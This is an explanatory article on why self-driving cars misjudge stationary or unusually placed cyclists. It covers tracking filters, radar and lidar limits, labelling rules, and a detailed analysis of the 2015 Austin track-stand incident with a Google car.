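# How self-driving cars misjudge stationary cyclists and other unusually placed road users, and how the errors are corrected

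## How does a self-driving car recognise a cyclist and judge whether the cyclist is moving?

A self-driving car runs on an automated driving system, the hardware and software that steers, accelerates and brakes without a human. The system has to track what other road users are, where they are, how fast they are moving and where they will probably be a few seconds later. People on or beside bicycles are hard to track in this way, especially when they are standing still, barely moving, or somewhere cyclists seldom stand. In 2015, a cyclist balancing on the pedals at a stop sign in Austin, Texas, repeatedly caused a Google self-driving car to stop. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. "Misclassification" is an imprecise term for such cases, because the software can be wrong about what an object is, how it is moving,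 or what it will do next, and fixing one of these faults may not fix the others.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects, each with a type, position, size, heading and speed. Path prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and speed for the car, and control turns that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

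Suppose a car is travelling along a city street at 40 km/h. Some way ahead, at the mouth of a side street on the right, a woman stands astride her bicycle with one foot on the ground, waiting for a gap in the traffic.

### From sensor readings to an object

A self-driving car detects a cyclist with cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras supply colour and texture, which help to tell a bicycle from a signpost. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and produces a cloud of points, from which the software works out the cyclist's shape and position. Radar also measures distance, and it uses the Doppler effect to measure directly how fast an object is moving towards or away from the sensor. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a similar division, with geometry coming from lidar, meaning from cameras and velocity from radar.

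The Doppler reading measures only motion along the line between the sensor and the object. If the woman rode straight out across the street, her path would be almost at right angles to that line, and the reading (after subtracting the car's own motion) would stay near zero, much as if she had not moved.

A detector, usually a trained neural network, takes these readings and puts a box around each object it finds. Each box carries a score for how confident the detector is and a class, meaning the kind of object, chosen from a short list. Uber's 2018 system had vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A box leaves out details such as whether a person is sitting or standing, as Waymo's *Utilizing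 key point and pose estimation for the task of autonomous driving* notes. This is one reason developers also mark points on the body.

### From single readings to a speed

A detection covers a single instant, so the software has to link detections of the same object over time to measure its motion reliably. The linked record is called a track. *Building Towards End-to-End Machine Learning Autonomy* (Sun, 2025) describes how Motional, a developer of driverless cars, does this. The tracker combines the detectors' outputs, matches new detections to existing objects, and estimates each object's position, velocity and acceleration. It starts a track once enough detections support it and drops the track after a certain time without new detections.

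The crudest way to estimate speed is to divide the change in position by the time between two readings. This can make a stationary cyclist appear to move. If the laser pulses hit mostly the cyclist's back in one sweep and more of the front wheel in the next, the centre of the cyclist's bounding box might shift by 5 cm in a tenth of a second, giving a speed of 0.5 m/s.

Many trackers deal with this by means of a Kalman filter, which predicts the object's next state, compares the prediction with the new reading, and moves its estimate only part of the way towards the reading. Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026), in *CANMOT*, set out the usual version, in which the prediction is simply that the object keeps its present velocity. For a single quantity, such as speed in one direction, the correction comes down to

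new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction), with K = P / (P + R).

P and R are variances that measure the uncertainty of the prediction and of the reading. If the filter predicts 0 m/s for the waiting cyclist, the reading is 0.5 m/s, and R is four times P, then K is 0.2 and the new estimate is 0.1 m/s. If R equals P, K is 0.5 and the new estimate is 0.25 m/s. At every step, the filter also adds a setting, Q, to P to represent how far real motion may depart from constant velocity.

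If engineers set K high, the filter responds quickly when the cyclist pushes off, but it also reacts to jitter in the readings. A lower K makes the estimate steadier but slower to change, and at 40 km/h the car travels 11 metres during each second of delay.

The right settings for a tracking filter depend on the class of object. Osterburg and colleagues explain that small objects return fewer lidar points, so their measured position scatters more, and that compact shapes give a less reliable heading than long vehicles do. Pedestrians can also turn abruptly, while a car's steering limits its sideways motion. The researchers gave each class its own noise values and tested the result on nuScenes, a public collection of labelled drives. On a tracking score out of 100, bicycles rose from 54.4 with an established tracker to 56.7, still far below cars at 86.5. The researchers tuned and scored on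 the same recordings, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. They also found that the standard filters greatly underestimated their own errors, so a planner that relies on the filters' error margins may leave too little room.

### What the class does after recognition

To avoid a collision, a car needs to know an object's class as well as its position and speed, because the class determines which motion model and likely goals the car assigns to the object. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker*, part of a free open-source driving system, has separate motion models for pedestrians, bicycles, cars and unknown objects. It runs the pedestrian and bicycle models side by side so that a track can switch between the two classes. By default, it estimates a velocity for unknown objects but does not pass it on.

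Forecasting depends on the class even more. Pedestrians move more slowly than cyclists but can change direction more suddenly, according to a Waymo safety report (2020). The WATonomous project's open-source code, listed on ROS Index, forecasts that vehicles will follow the lanes and that pedestrians will keep a constant velocity, with some variation in intent. It uses a hybrid of the two methods for cyclists. The NTSB found that when Uber's 2018 system classed an object in a travel lane as a vehicle, it assigned the object the goal of moving along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated the object's current position as fixed.

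If something at the mouth of the side street creeps towards the main road at 1 m/s, the car's forecast depends on how it classifies the object. If it chooses "pedestrian", it will probably predict that the object will go straight across the street and enter the car's lane within a few seconds. If it chooses "cyclist", it may predict that the object will speed up, turn right and ride along with the traffic. If it chooses "parked object", it treats the movement as measurement noise and predicts that the object will stay where it is. The planner might therefore brake for a pedestrian, move over for a cyclist and drive on past a parked object, even though the position and speed are the same in all three cases.

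The estimated speed can also change the forecasting method. An older version of Autoware's forecasting module, described in *map based prediction*, uses the road map only for objects above a set minimum speed. Near that minimum, a difference of a few tenths of a metre per second in the estimate can switch the module from one method to another.

### Three kinds of error

In a class error, the software puts an object in the wrong category. For example, it might classify a courier who has stopped at the kerb astride a cargo bike with a large box on the front as a parked car. The position and the speed of zero are correct, but the forecast no longer allows for a rider who could set off and move out into the road.

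In a motion error, the software estimates a road user's speed or heading incorrectly. For example, a cyclist waits at a red light while a bus passes between her and the car. When she comes back into view, the sensors detect a different part of the bicycle, so the centre of her bounding box jumps forward and the software estimates that she is rolling into the junction at 2 m/s.

A forecast error occurs when the software correctly detects what a road user is doing now but wrongly predicts what they will do in the next few seconds. For example, a cyclist is riding along the right-hand edge of the road at 15 km/h, and the software has his class, position and speed right. It forecasts that he will carry straight on, but he moves left to get round an open car door.

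One error can cause another, which *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) identifies as a persistent weakness of modular designs. The car's forecast for the courier was also wrong, but only because it had misclassified him, so better forecasting code would not have helped. It is therefore useful to name a failure after the earliest error, and to reserve "forecast error" for cases where the car got the class and motion right.

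Misclassifying an object can also distort its speed estimate, because some trackers set the filter's noise values by class. *Towards Accurate State Estimation* (2025) describes a related effect in which the estimate drifts, particularly for distant or hidden objects, when the motion model does not match how the object moves.

### Still or moving: the four combinations

For the woman at the side street, who would enter the car's path only by moving, truth and estimate can combine in four ways.

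| | Software estimates that she is still | Software estimates that she is moving off |
|---|---|---|
| **She is still** | Correct: the car passes with some room to spare | Motion error: the car brakes or waits for someone who is not coming |
| **She is moving off** | Motion error: the car keeps its speed and brakes late or not at all | Correct: the car slows in time |

Failing to brake can kill someone, whereas a needless stop mostly wastes time. A needless stop still carries some risk, because the driver behind may not expect it. According to the NTSB, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB report does not attribute these crashes to needless braking, so the figure shows only that this is a common way for such cars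 to get hit.

How dangerous each error is also depends on where the cyclist is. If she has stopped in the car's own lane, the dangerous error is to judge that she is moving, because an estimate that she is riding ahead at 15 km/h makes the gap look safer than it is.

### Missed detections and false alarms

The detector first has to find the cyclist. It can miss a real object, or it can raise a false alarm by listing an object that is not there or reporting a danger where none exists. The software keeps only detections whose confidence score reaches a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces misses but can add false alarms. For example, if a cyclist half hidden by a van scores 0.40 and a bush that looks like a cyclist scores 0.45, a threshold of 0.5 drops both and a threshold of 0.3 keeps both. No threshold can keep the cyclist and drop the bush, because the bush has the higher score.

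Tests by Osterburg and colleagues show a mild version of this trade-off, although they changed the filter's noise values, not the detector. One setting gave 83,876 correct results and 12,251 false ones, while another gave 84,340 correct and 12,957 false. The trade-off does not always occur. A filter with one set of noise values for all classes, fixed to the map's axes, did worse than the first setting on both counts, with 83,474 correct results and 12,442 false ones. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both takes a better model or better data.

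Judging motion involves the same trade-off. Software that counts every small shift as movement will stop for cyclists who are only shifting their weight, but software that waits for a clear signal will react late to those who set off slowly. By default, Autoware treats an object as static below 1.38 m/s, about walking pace, and as moving above 5.5 m/s. A cyclist just pushing off would count as static, though Autoware uses these limits to decide when to discard duplicate objects, not when to brake.

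Developers can also deal with false alarms later, when the system decides whether to brake. Uber's 2018 system held back hard braking for one second after it recognised an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, but the delay also applied in real emergencies.

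### Systems that learn several steps together

By 2025 and 2026, developers were describing systems that no longer keep all these steps separate. Sun reports that Motional replaced a series of tracking models with a single one because information was lost between one model and the next. Tesla went further and replaced its older code with an "end-to-end" design, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded and notes that such systems often still have distinct internal parts, which are trained together around the final driving behaviour.

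Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model in which one part combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. This part produces a list of objects and their attributes, along with embeddings, which are learned strings of numbers that carry information that doesn't fit in the object list. A second part uses both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's path. During training, corrections can pass back through the whole model, so the perception part learns from its effect on the driving as well as from labelled objects. A separate layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

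Waymo has a commercial interest in this design. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. The company's two posts explain how its system works, but they give no error rates for classifying road users, detecting their motion or forecasting their movements, so readers can't tell how often it misjudges a cyclist.

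When a system still produces a list of objects, engineers can compare the list with what was really on the road to see which error occurred. A model that goes straight from camera images to steering commands produces no such list, so they have to infer the error from how the car behaves. They can rerun a needless stop in simulation and change one thing at a time. If the car drives on once they remove the small shifts in the cyclist's position, the fault probably lies in how the model estimates motion. If the car responds to a cyclist exactly as it does to a parked car in the same spot, the model is probably not distinguishing between them. If the car behaves sensibly until the cyclist turns, and the cyclist had ample room to make a turn that any driver would have allowed for, the fault is likely in the model's forecast of the cyclist's path.

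## What happened when a Google car met a cyclist balancing at a stop sign?

In August 2015, Gregg Tatum, a cyclist in Austin, Texas, described on the Road Bike Review forum how a Google self-driving car had repeatedly started and stopped in front of him at a four-way stop. At these junctions everyone has to stop, and the first to arrive goes first. Tatum, who rode about 6,000 miles a year, later retold the story to a trade site, Robotics Trends. Google had brought its tests to Austin that July. The press coverage is based on Tatum's two accounts, and Google released no recording from the car to check them against.

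### Tatum's two accounts

The Spokesman-Review's *Bike or Google car* reprints the forum post. Tatum wrote that the car, a Lexus, reached its stop line a fraction of a second before he reached his, so it had the right of way. He waited in a track stand, balancing the stopped bicycle with both feet on the pedals by making small movements of the wheel and his body. The car didn't move for several seconds. When it started to go, he rolled forward an inch and it stopped immediately. When it tried again, he had to rock the bicycle to keep his balance, and it stopped abruptly. He wrote that this went on for about two minutes and the car never got past the middle of the junction.

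In the retelling quoted in *A Cyclist's Encounter with an Indecisive Google Self-Driving Car* (Crowe, 2015), the car came from the street to Tatum's left, and he did the track stand because he didn't want to unclip his shoes from the pedals. Each time the car inched forward, he rocked the handlebars or shifted his weight, and it stopped. This happened three times before the car rolled on.

The accounts agree on who arrived first and on the basic pattern, but their timings are less consistent. Three rounds with ten-second pauses would have taken little more than half a minute. To fill two minutes, each round would have had to last 40 seconds, which is longer than "several seconds" usually means.

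They also differ on what moved. If the bicycle rolled an inch, all of it moved towards the junction, and the software would have detected a real but tiny advance. If the rider turned the handlebars, the front wheel and the rider's arms swung while the frame stayed almost still, so the software would have detected movement without any advance.

Tatum's belief that his movements caused the stops is plausible but hard to confirm. He said he held still between rounds, but a balancing rider makes small corrections almost constantly and may not notice them all. Almost any stop by the car would therefore have coincided with some movement of the bicycle.

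The order of arrival is also uncertain because a fraction of a second is hard to judge from a moving bicycle. When two vehicles reach a four-way stop together, the usual American rule gives priority to the one on the right, and Tatum was on the car's right. If the software recorded a tie, that would be a reason for the car to let him go first and to yield again whenever he seemed to be taking his turn.

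Tatum also could not tell whether the software was driving the whole time. The Texas Tribune's *Here's What it's Like to Ride in a Google Self-driving Car* (2015) describes a 15-minute trip in Austin during which control returned to the human driver twice. On an earlier ride in California, a reporter for The Atlantic Cities watched a Google car make several false starts at a row of traffic cones until the test driver took the wheel and steered round them. The encounter with the cyclist in Austin may also have ended with the human driver taking over.

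### How the story changed in the press

Several outlets changed details that affect the diagnosis of the car's behavior. IBTimes UK wrote that the Lexus stopped a second after Tatum, which would have given him the right of way and meant the car was correct to wait at first. The same article combined the three rounds from the retelling with the two minutes from the forum post, as though Tatum had given both in one account.

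Three news reports differ from Tatum's account. Smithsonian magazine's *Google's Driverless Car Got Confused By A Cyclist* reported that the car essentially froze in the junction for almost two minutes, but Tatum described repeated starts. Repeated starts suggest that an estimate or a decision kept changing, whereas a long freeze would suggest that the software had found no acceptable way forward. Engadget's *Google's self-driving cars can't handle bicycle track stands* described the car as lurching forward and then braking whenever the bicycle moved. In Tatum's account, the car set off after a pause, and he moved before it braked, not before it started. 9to5Google reported that the car stopped every time he moved forward an inch or so, but Tatum mentioned rolling an inch only once.

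Other writers tried to explain the car's behavior. Bajekal's *How A Fixed Gear Bike Can Mess With Google's Self-Driving Cars*, in Time, said the car was struggling to work out whether the rider was moving forward. That is a reasonable guess, but she presented it as part of the cyclist's account, and he had written only that the car had apparently detected him. Gizmodo's *A Cyclist's Track Stand Befuddled One of Google's Self-Driving Cars* claimed that Google's cars automatically stop if they perceive a person, car or cyclist in motion. This can't be right as a general rule, because a car that followed it would hardly ever move in a city, and The Texas Tribune's reporter had ridden in one of Google's cars through stop-and-go traffic.

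The cycling news site road.cc and Smithsonian magazine reported that Tatum was on a fixed-gear bicycle, but Gizmodo pointed out that he had not said so. The type of bicycle has some bearing on what the sensors detected. The pedals of a fixed-gear bicycle turn with the rear wheel, so a rider can drive it backwards as well as forwards while balancing. A rider on an ordinary bicycle has to use a slope or a shift of weight to roll back, because pedalling backwards does not drive the wheel.

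### Was it a misclassification?

Google's response gives little support to the idea that the software mistook Tatum for something else. In a statement carried by The Robot Report, a spokesperson said the software recognised cyclists as a "special category of object on the road", distinct from vehicles and pedestrians. Google's *The latest chapter for the self-driving car* had already described software that could detect a cyclist's gestures indicating a possible turn. Both statements are general, so they don't show how the software classified Tatum that day. It might have labelled him a pedestrian, because a typical cyclist doesn't stand upright on the pedals and hardly move. The car would also have stopped if the software had classified him as a pedestrian about to step off the kerb.

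The car could have behaved as he described without a class error, because a correctly labelled cyclist who seemed to be setting off would also have made it stop. It waited for him and apparently stopped just as he moved, so the detector had probably found him. The software may have made a motion error, for example by measuring 0.3 m/s for a bicycle that was only rocking, or a forecast error, by measuring the inch of movement correctly but predicting that he would continue into the junction.

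The fault may also have occurred later, in planning. The software could have correctly judged Tatum's class, speed and likely path and still stopped because its safety margin did not allow even a small chance that he would go. Something similar seems to have happened at the traffic cones in California. Dmitri Dolgov, who led the car's software development, told The Atlantic Cities that the system appeared to have detected the cones correctly, but that the planner was conservative and did not change lanes. Chris Urmson, the head of Google's project, said in July 2015 that the cars were "a little more cautious than they need to be" (Fortune, 2015).

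Google's log of the encounter could have shown what caused the car's behavior if it recorded the class, speed and predicted path that the software assigned to Tatum. If all three were right, engineers would have had to look for the cause in the planner.

### Templeton's explanation

Explaining the incident to Robotics Trends, Brad Templeton, a consultant who had once worked with Google's team, said that if a driver at a four-way stop doesn't assert the right of way, others will take it, even if they arrived later. A car that won't advance while anyone else is present can therefore wait a very long time. Templeton said that Google had dealt with this early on by programming its cars to move forward more assertively at these junctions.

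Other reports support that part of his explanation. The Week quotes the New York Times on a 2009 test in which a Google car couldn't get through a four-way stop because it kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward. In *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential* (Johnson, 2014), Nathaniel Fairfield, who led a team that wrote fixes for problems found in road tests, said the cars had begun to inch forward decisively when it was their turn, so that other drivers wouldn't try to beat them through the junction.

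Software that inches a car forward to claim its turn also has to watch for other drivers doing the same. Templeton suggested that the Google car mistook Tatum's wobbling for an aggressive attempt to claim the junction. The car would then have yielded. Once the bicycle looked still, the car would have inched forward to take its turn, seen another wobble and stopped again. Tatum was also waiting, so neither ended the cycle. Templeton noted that human drivers get into the same exchange, each waving the other through, and that some end it by going first.

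Templeton's explanation is an outsider's guess. He knew the project, but he was describing what the problem "sounds like" from Tatum's story, and nothing suggests that he had seen the car's data. His explanation also leaves open whether the software made its mistake in estimating Tatum's current motion or in predicting what Tatum would do next. Either way, it would have concluded that Tatum was about to go.

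### How noise can make a still cyclist seem to set off

A worked example shows how easily this could happen. The numbers are illustrative, not Google's, but the time between readings is realistic, since The Atlantic Cities reported that the car's roof lidar turned ten times a second.

Suppose the software measures the cyclist's position every 0.1 s, and each measurement has a random error of about 5 cm. To estimate his speed, it fits a straight line to the last N positions and takes the slope. This is simpler than the Kalman filter, but it involves the same choice between a steady estimate and a quick one. If the errors are independent of each other, the standard error of the speed, which is the typical size of the mistake, is

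standard error = noise / (interval × √(N(N² − 1)/12)).

With five positions, the standard error is 0.05 / (0.1 × √10), or about 0.16 m/s. With ten positions, the standard error falls to about 0.055 m/s. A bicycle that rolls an inch in half a second moves at 0.05 m/s, so with five positions the typical error is about three times the real speed.

Suppose the software treats any forward speed above 0.1 m/s as a sign that the cyclist has set off. The table gives the chance that a single fit puts a motionless cyclist's speed above this threshold, assuming normally distributed errors. The last column shows how long the software would take, without noise, to detect a cyclist accelerating from rest at 1 m/s².

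| Positions in the fit | Standard error of speed | Chance that a still cyclist seems to set off | Time to notice a real start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 m/s | 26% | 0.3 s |
| 10 | 0.055 m/s | 3.5% | 0.5 s |
| 20 | 0.019 m/s | almost none | 0.8 s |

If the car needs four seconds to cross the junction, it makes eight separate five-position fits in that time. The chance that a motionless cyclist stays below the threshold in all eight is 0.74⁸, or about 9%, so the car would nearly always stop at least once, wait for the estimate to settle and try again. With ten positions per fit, the car makes only four separate fits, and the chance of an uninterrupted crossing rises to about 87%. Both percentages are too high, because real software would repeat the fit every 0.1 s, giving the estimate more chances to exceed the threshold.

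The cyclist's inch of movement makes little difference. A true speed of 0.05 m/s raises the chance of crossing the threshold in one five-position fit from 26% to about 38%. A car with these settings would have stopped and started even for a motionless cyclist with one foot on the ground.

A longer window reacts more slowly because it includes more readings from before the cyclist set off, which lower the slope. In the example, going from five positions to twenty delays detection of a real start by half a second. This hardly matters for a car creeping through a junction, but a car approaching at 40 km/h would cover 5.5 metres in that time.

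Averaging also works less well on errors that persist from one reading to the next. As the car inches forward, its view of the bicycle changes, and the centre of the box may drift steadily in one direction for several readings, much as it would if the bicycle were moving. The car's own movement could have contributed to the false reading, which would fit Tatum's description of stops that came just after the car had started.

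### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

Engineers could also keep the short window and raise the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 m/s, fewer than one in a thousand five-position fits would show a still cyclist setting off, and the software would detect a real start after about 0.7 s. However, a single high threshold can make a slow rider look stopped. Suppose a cyclist sets off at 1 m/s, then hesitates and slows to 0.4 m/s while still rolling into the junction. About three-quarters of the fits would put him below the threshold, so the software would mostly treat him as stopped, and the car might pull out in front of him. At a true speed of 0.5 m/s, about half the estimates would fall on each side of the threshold, and the car would again start and stop repeatedly.

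Using two thresholds reduces this problem. The software changes its label from "still" to "moving" only when the estimated speed rises above 0.5 m/s, and changes it back only when the estimate falls below 0.1 m/s. Between those speeds it keeps the previous label. This is called hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off too often. The wobbling cyclist's estimated speed almost never reaches 0.5 m/s, so he stays "still". The hesitant cyclist stays "moving", because at 0.4 m/s only about 3% of the fits fall below 0.1 m/s.

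Hysteresis is less effective for a cyclist who creeps away from a standstill at 0.4 m/s and never goes faster. Each separate fit has only about a 26% chance of exceeding the upper threshold, so on average the software would take around two seconds to detect the movement, by which time he would have rolled 80 cm. It could detect the movement sooner by also checking his distance from where he stopped, which stays small during a track stand but grows steadily as he leaves. With a limit of 30 cm, six times the noise in a single reading, the check would detect the creeping cyclist after about 0.75 s and would not be triggered by a roll of an inch. It can still fail if the centre of the box jumps by more than 30 cm when a half-hidden bicycle comes fully into view.

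Google's software may not have contained a simple speed threshold of this kind. The Atlantic Cities described a probabilistic model that estimated what objects would do next from what they had been doing. Such a model might give a 10% chance that the cyclist will set off, instead of a yes or no. The planner still has to turn that probability into a decision to drive or stop, and if the probability hovers around the level at which the decision changes, the car will hesitate in the same way. One remedy is to let the car continue very slowly while the probability is moderate, since it can then still stop within a short distance if the cyclist sets off.

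### What is known about a fix

Google didn't say what had gone wrong in Austin. The spokesperson told Robotics Trends that the company was "not able to look into this particular situation" because its cars drove so many hours and miles every day. The spokesperson welcomed the story as the kind of feedback Google wanted from the public, but didn't promise to change the software. Templeton guessed that the team had logged the event and would improve how the car handled track stands, but no published evidence shows that the team did.

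Tatum wrote that the two men in the car were laughing and punching things into a laptop, and he supposed they were changing the code to teach the car what to do. They were more likely taking notes. The Texas Tribune's reporter watched the employee in the passenger seat follow the sensor data on a laptop, and wrote that developers would later study the recordings to find out why the software had handed over control. On the California ride, Dolgov's laptop had a comment box for recording anything of interest. He said the team would remove the disk afterwards, import the log and flag the problem to developers, who would add it to a database of test scenarios. If the Austin crew followed the same procedure, any correction would have come after the drive.

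Google was also making its cars less cautious in general. Fortune reported in September 2015 that the company was designing them to drive more like people, which included creeping at stop signs and pausing less often. It also said that human drivers had rear-ended Google's cars in 12 of their 16 minor accidents, possibly because the cars were overcautious. Such changes might have shortened the standoff with Tatum without making the software better at recognising a track stand. They could also make a car more likely to pull out in front of a cyclist who was setting off, unless the estimates of motion improved.

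Google described how its cars handle cyclists in a monthly report published in July 2016. According to passages quoted in *Google Self-Driving Cars Have Learned How to Interpret Cyclists' Hand Signals* (Korosec, 2016), the company had taught its software to recognise common riding behaviours by observing cyclists on public roads and on a private test track. The software could detect hand signals and remember them, because riders often signal well before they turn. Other passages, quoted in road.cc, describe a car that gives a cyclist more room beside an open car door and doesn't squeeze past one who has moved to the centre of the lane. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google is teaching its self-driving cars to share the road with cyclists* notes that the software could identify bicycles of many shapes and sizes. None of the quoted passages mentions a cyclist balancing at a junction, and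 most concern riders who are already moving.

Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, and neither appears to have explained since then how its software handles a track stand. In WGBH's *Bikes may have to talk to self-driving cars for safety's sake* (2017), Fairfield, by then Waymo's principal software engineer, spoke about the need to predict what cyclists would do next and described rides the team had staged to collect data. In a post about cyclist safety, Waymo (2019) showed a video in which its car predicts that a rider will leave the bicycle lane to get round a parked trailer. When road.cc covered the video, it mentioned the Austin track stand and repeated that the company had welcomed the incident.

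## Why are stopped cyclists and unridden bicycles hard to classify?

A balancing rider like Tatum is hard to classify because much of what distinguishes a cyclist from a pedestrian or a parked bicycle is movement. Once the rider stops, the sensors detect only a thin shape that returns few laser points. Radar software often treats that shape as background, like walls and lamp posts. The labelled recordings that developers use to train detectors also follow different rules about how to label it.

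### Few laser points and a pedestrian's outline

A lidar records a point only where a beam hits something, and most of the space inside a bicycle's outline is empty, so it returns few points for its size. Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MR-LiDAR*, measured this effect with four lidars of 16 to 128 beams. They mounted each one in turn on a 1.5-metre bracket beside a straight campus road while cars, SUVs, e-bikes and bicycles passed at 10 km/h. With the 128-beam sensor, a bicycle about 20 m away returned about as many points as a car about 40 m away.

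An object's apparent width and height both shrink in proportion to its distance, so the number of points falls roughly with the square of the distance:

points ∝ (width × height) / distance².

Doubling the distance therefore leaves about a quarter of the points. If a bicycle at 20 m returns as many points as a car at 40 m, it returns roughly a quarter as many as a car at 20 m. The researchers' calculations fit the vertical half of this rule, since the number of lidar beams that cross a car roughly halves each time the distance doubles, from 43 of 80 beams at 20 m to 21 at 40 m and 10 at 80 m.

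With fewer than 40 points on an object, the team could not reliably determine its size, position or orientation from a single sweep. Cars fell below that limit at about 20 m with the 16-beam lidar but stayed above it beyond 80 m with the 128-beam one. The distances would differ for a lidar on a car's roof, and the bicycles in the test were moving. The gap between bicycles and cars should hold better under other conditions, since it comes mainly from their shapes.

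The angle of view also affects how much of a bicycle a lidar detects. If a lidar takes a reading every 0.2° around the horizon, neighbouring readings are 14 cm apart at 40 m. A bicycle 1.8 m long then spans about 13 readings from the side. From the front or back, handlebars 60 cm wide span about four, and the tyre is narrower than the gap between two readings. Most of the remaining points come from the rider's body, which is about as wide and tall as a pedestrian's. A rider who puts a foot down looks even more like a pedestrian, because she sits more upright and one leg is straight. From the side, she can look like someone standing next to an object.

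Chen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Research on Pedestrian and Cyclist Classification Method Based on Micro-Doppler Effect*, report that pedestrians and cyclists are often misclassified because their shapes are similar. *STD* (2019), a paper on a lidar detector, notes that pedestrians return so few points that they are hard to tell from telegraph poles. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2020) report in *Faraway-Frustum* that even humans cannot tell object shapes apart in lidar points beyond 60 m. Their system takes the class of a distant object from the camera image and uses lidar only to locate it. This works if the camera has enough light. A car travelling at 40 km/h takes a little over five seconds to cover 60 m, so it has time to revise an early mistake.

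### Radar loses the signature of pedalling

Radar can distinguish a moving cyclist from a pedestrian in a way that doesn't depend on shape. An object approaching at speed v shifts the frequency of the returning signal by

frequency shift = 2 × v × f / c,

where f is the radar's own frequency and c is the speed of light. At 77 GHz, a common frequency for car radars, each metre per second adds about 510 Hz.

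When a cyclist rides straight towards the radar at 3 m/s, the radar measures 3 m/s for the frame and the rider's trunk. The bottom of each tyre, however, is momentarily still where it touches the road, and the top moves forward at 6 m/s. If the rider turns 17 cm cranks once a second, the feet circle at about 1.1 m/s, so their measured speeds vary between 1.9 and 4.1 m/s. *Application of Deep Learning on Millimeter-Wave Radar Signals* calls the pattern from such moving parts a micro-Doppler signature. A walking person's arms and legs produce a different pattern, and a classifier can learn to separate the two.

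When the bicycle stops and the rider's feet are still, all these readings fall to zero and the signature disappears. A track stand leaves only a trace of it. If the bicycle rolls forward at 0.05 m/s, even the tops of its tyres move at only 0.1 m/s. The radars used for the public recordings in *RadarScenes* (Schumann, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) have a stated speed accuracy of 0.1 km/h, or about 0.03 m/s. Such a sensor might just detect the roll, but it would be unlikely to recognise a bicycle from it.

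Researchers have mostly developed these classifiers for people in motion. Chen and colleagues built theirs on radar echoes from pedestrians and cyclists moving forward. In their examples, a man walks towards the sensor at a constant 1 m/s and a cyclist rides towards it at a constant 3 m/s. *A New Method for Traffic Participant Recognition Using Doppler Radar Signature* describes training on simulated radar data, in which the cyclist travels at a constant, randomly chosen speed and never stops or sets off. Good results on such data would reveal little about how well a classifier recognises riders waiting at a junction.

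Many car radars can't supply the full signature even for a moving rider. *Motion Classification and Height Estimation of Pedestrians Using Sparse Radar Data* (2021) notes that most output a short list of points, each with a position and a speed, and don't let engineers extract the original spectrogram. *CNN based Road User Detection using the 3D Radar Cube* (2020) reports an average of three such points per cyclist in about an hour of city driving, with about a fifth of the cyclists having only one. A single point has only one speed, so it can't show the spread of speeds that identifies a bicycle.

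### Why radar software sets aside what stands still

After the software subtracts the car's own motion, a stopped cyclist has a radar speed of zero, like every kerb, wall and lamp post in view. Schumann and colleagues explain that developers often handle stationary objects and moving road users as two separate tasks. Software can combine readings of a stationary object over a long period to build a denser picture, but doing this with a moving object would smear the picture. Developers can easily separate the two groups by their Doppler readings.

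Stationary radar returns are also very common. In RadarScenes, which covers 4.3 hours of driving, more than 90% of the 118.9 million radar points are labeled "static". The recordings came from 2D radars, which don't measure height, so a bridge overhead and an obstacle on the road can look alike. *Histogram-based Deep Learning for Automotive Radar* (2023) describes a classifier with separate categories for things a car can drive over, such as a manhole cover, and things it can drive under, such as a bridge. A car that braked for every stationary return would stop for both.

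The sideways position is also uncertain. The RadarScenes sensors are accurate to 0.5° straight ahead and 2° at the edges of their view. At 50 m, those errors equal 0.4 m and 1.7 m, and the larger one could make a cyclist at the kerb appear to be in the car's lane.

Schumann and colleagues labelled only road users in motion and marked everything else as static, including people who had stopped. If an object stood still for more than half a second, they gave it a new identity when it moved again. A woman who rides up to a red light, waits and rides on therefore appears in the labels as two different cyclists. A network trained on these labels learns to treat her as background while she waits. It also can't learn to use the best clue that she is a cyclist, which is that she rode there.

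Later projects added their own labelling rules. *Simultaneous Clutter Detection and Semantic Segmentation of Moving Objects for Automotive Radar* (2023) separated false readings from real stationary objects in the RadarScenes background, but put all the real ones into one group. *Redefining Radar Segmentation* (2025) also used training data without individual labels for static objects. It relabelled any moving object that appeared for less than about 0.3 s as non-moving, because such brief tracks were common on the side-facing radars. A cyclist who pushed off and disappeared behind a van within that time would also be labelled non-moving.

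Radar software can classify stationary objects as well as moving ones. The recordings for *Histogram-based Deep Learning for Automotive Radar* include stationary objects, and its classifier handles them. Even a system that separates moving from stationary objects may still record an obstacle where the cyclist is, without identifying it as a person who might ride off. Cameras and lidar can make that identification, so the radar's failure to do so matters most in the dark or at long range.

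Lidar software that relies on motion has the same weakness. *Drosophila-Inspired 3D Moving Object Detection Based on Point Clouds* (2020) describes a detector that looks for movement between sweeps. It missed a pedestrian because they were walking too slowly, and it raised a false alarm for a static object when something passing in front changed which of the object's points were visible.

### One scene, several correct answers

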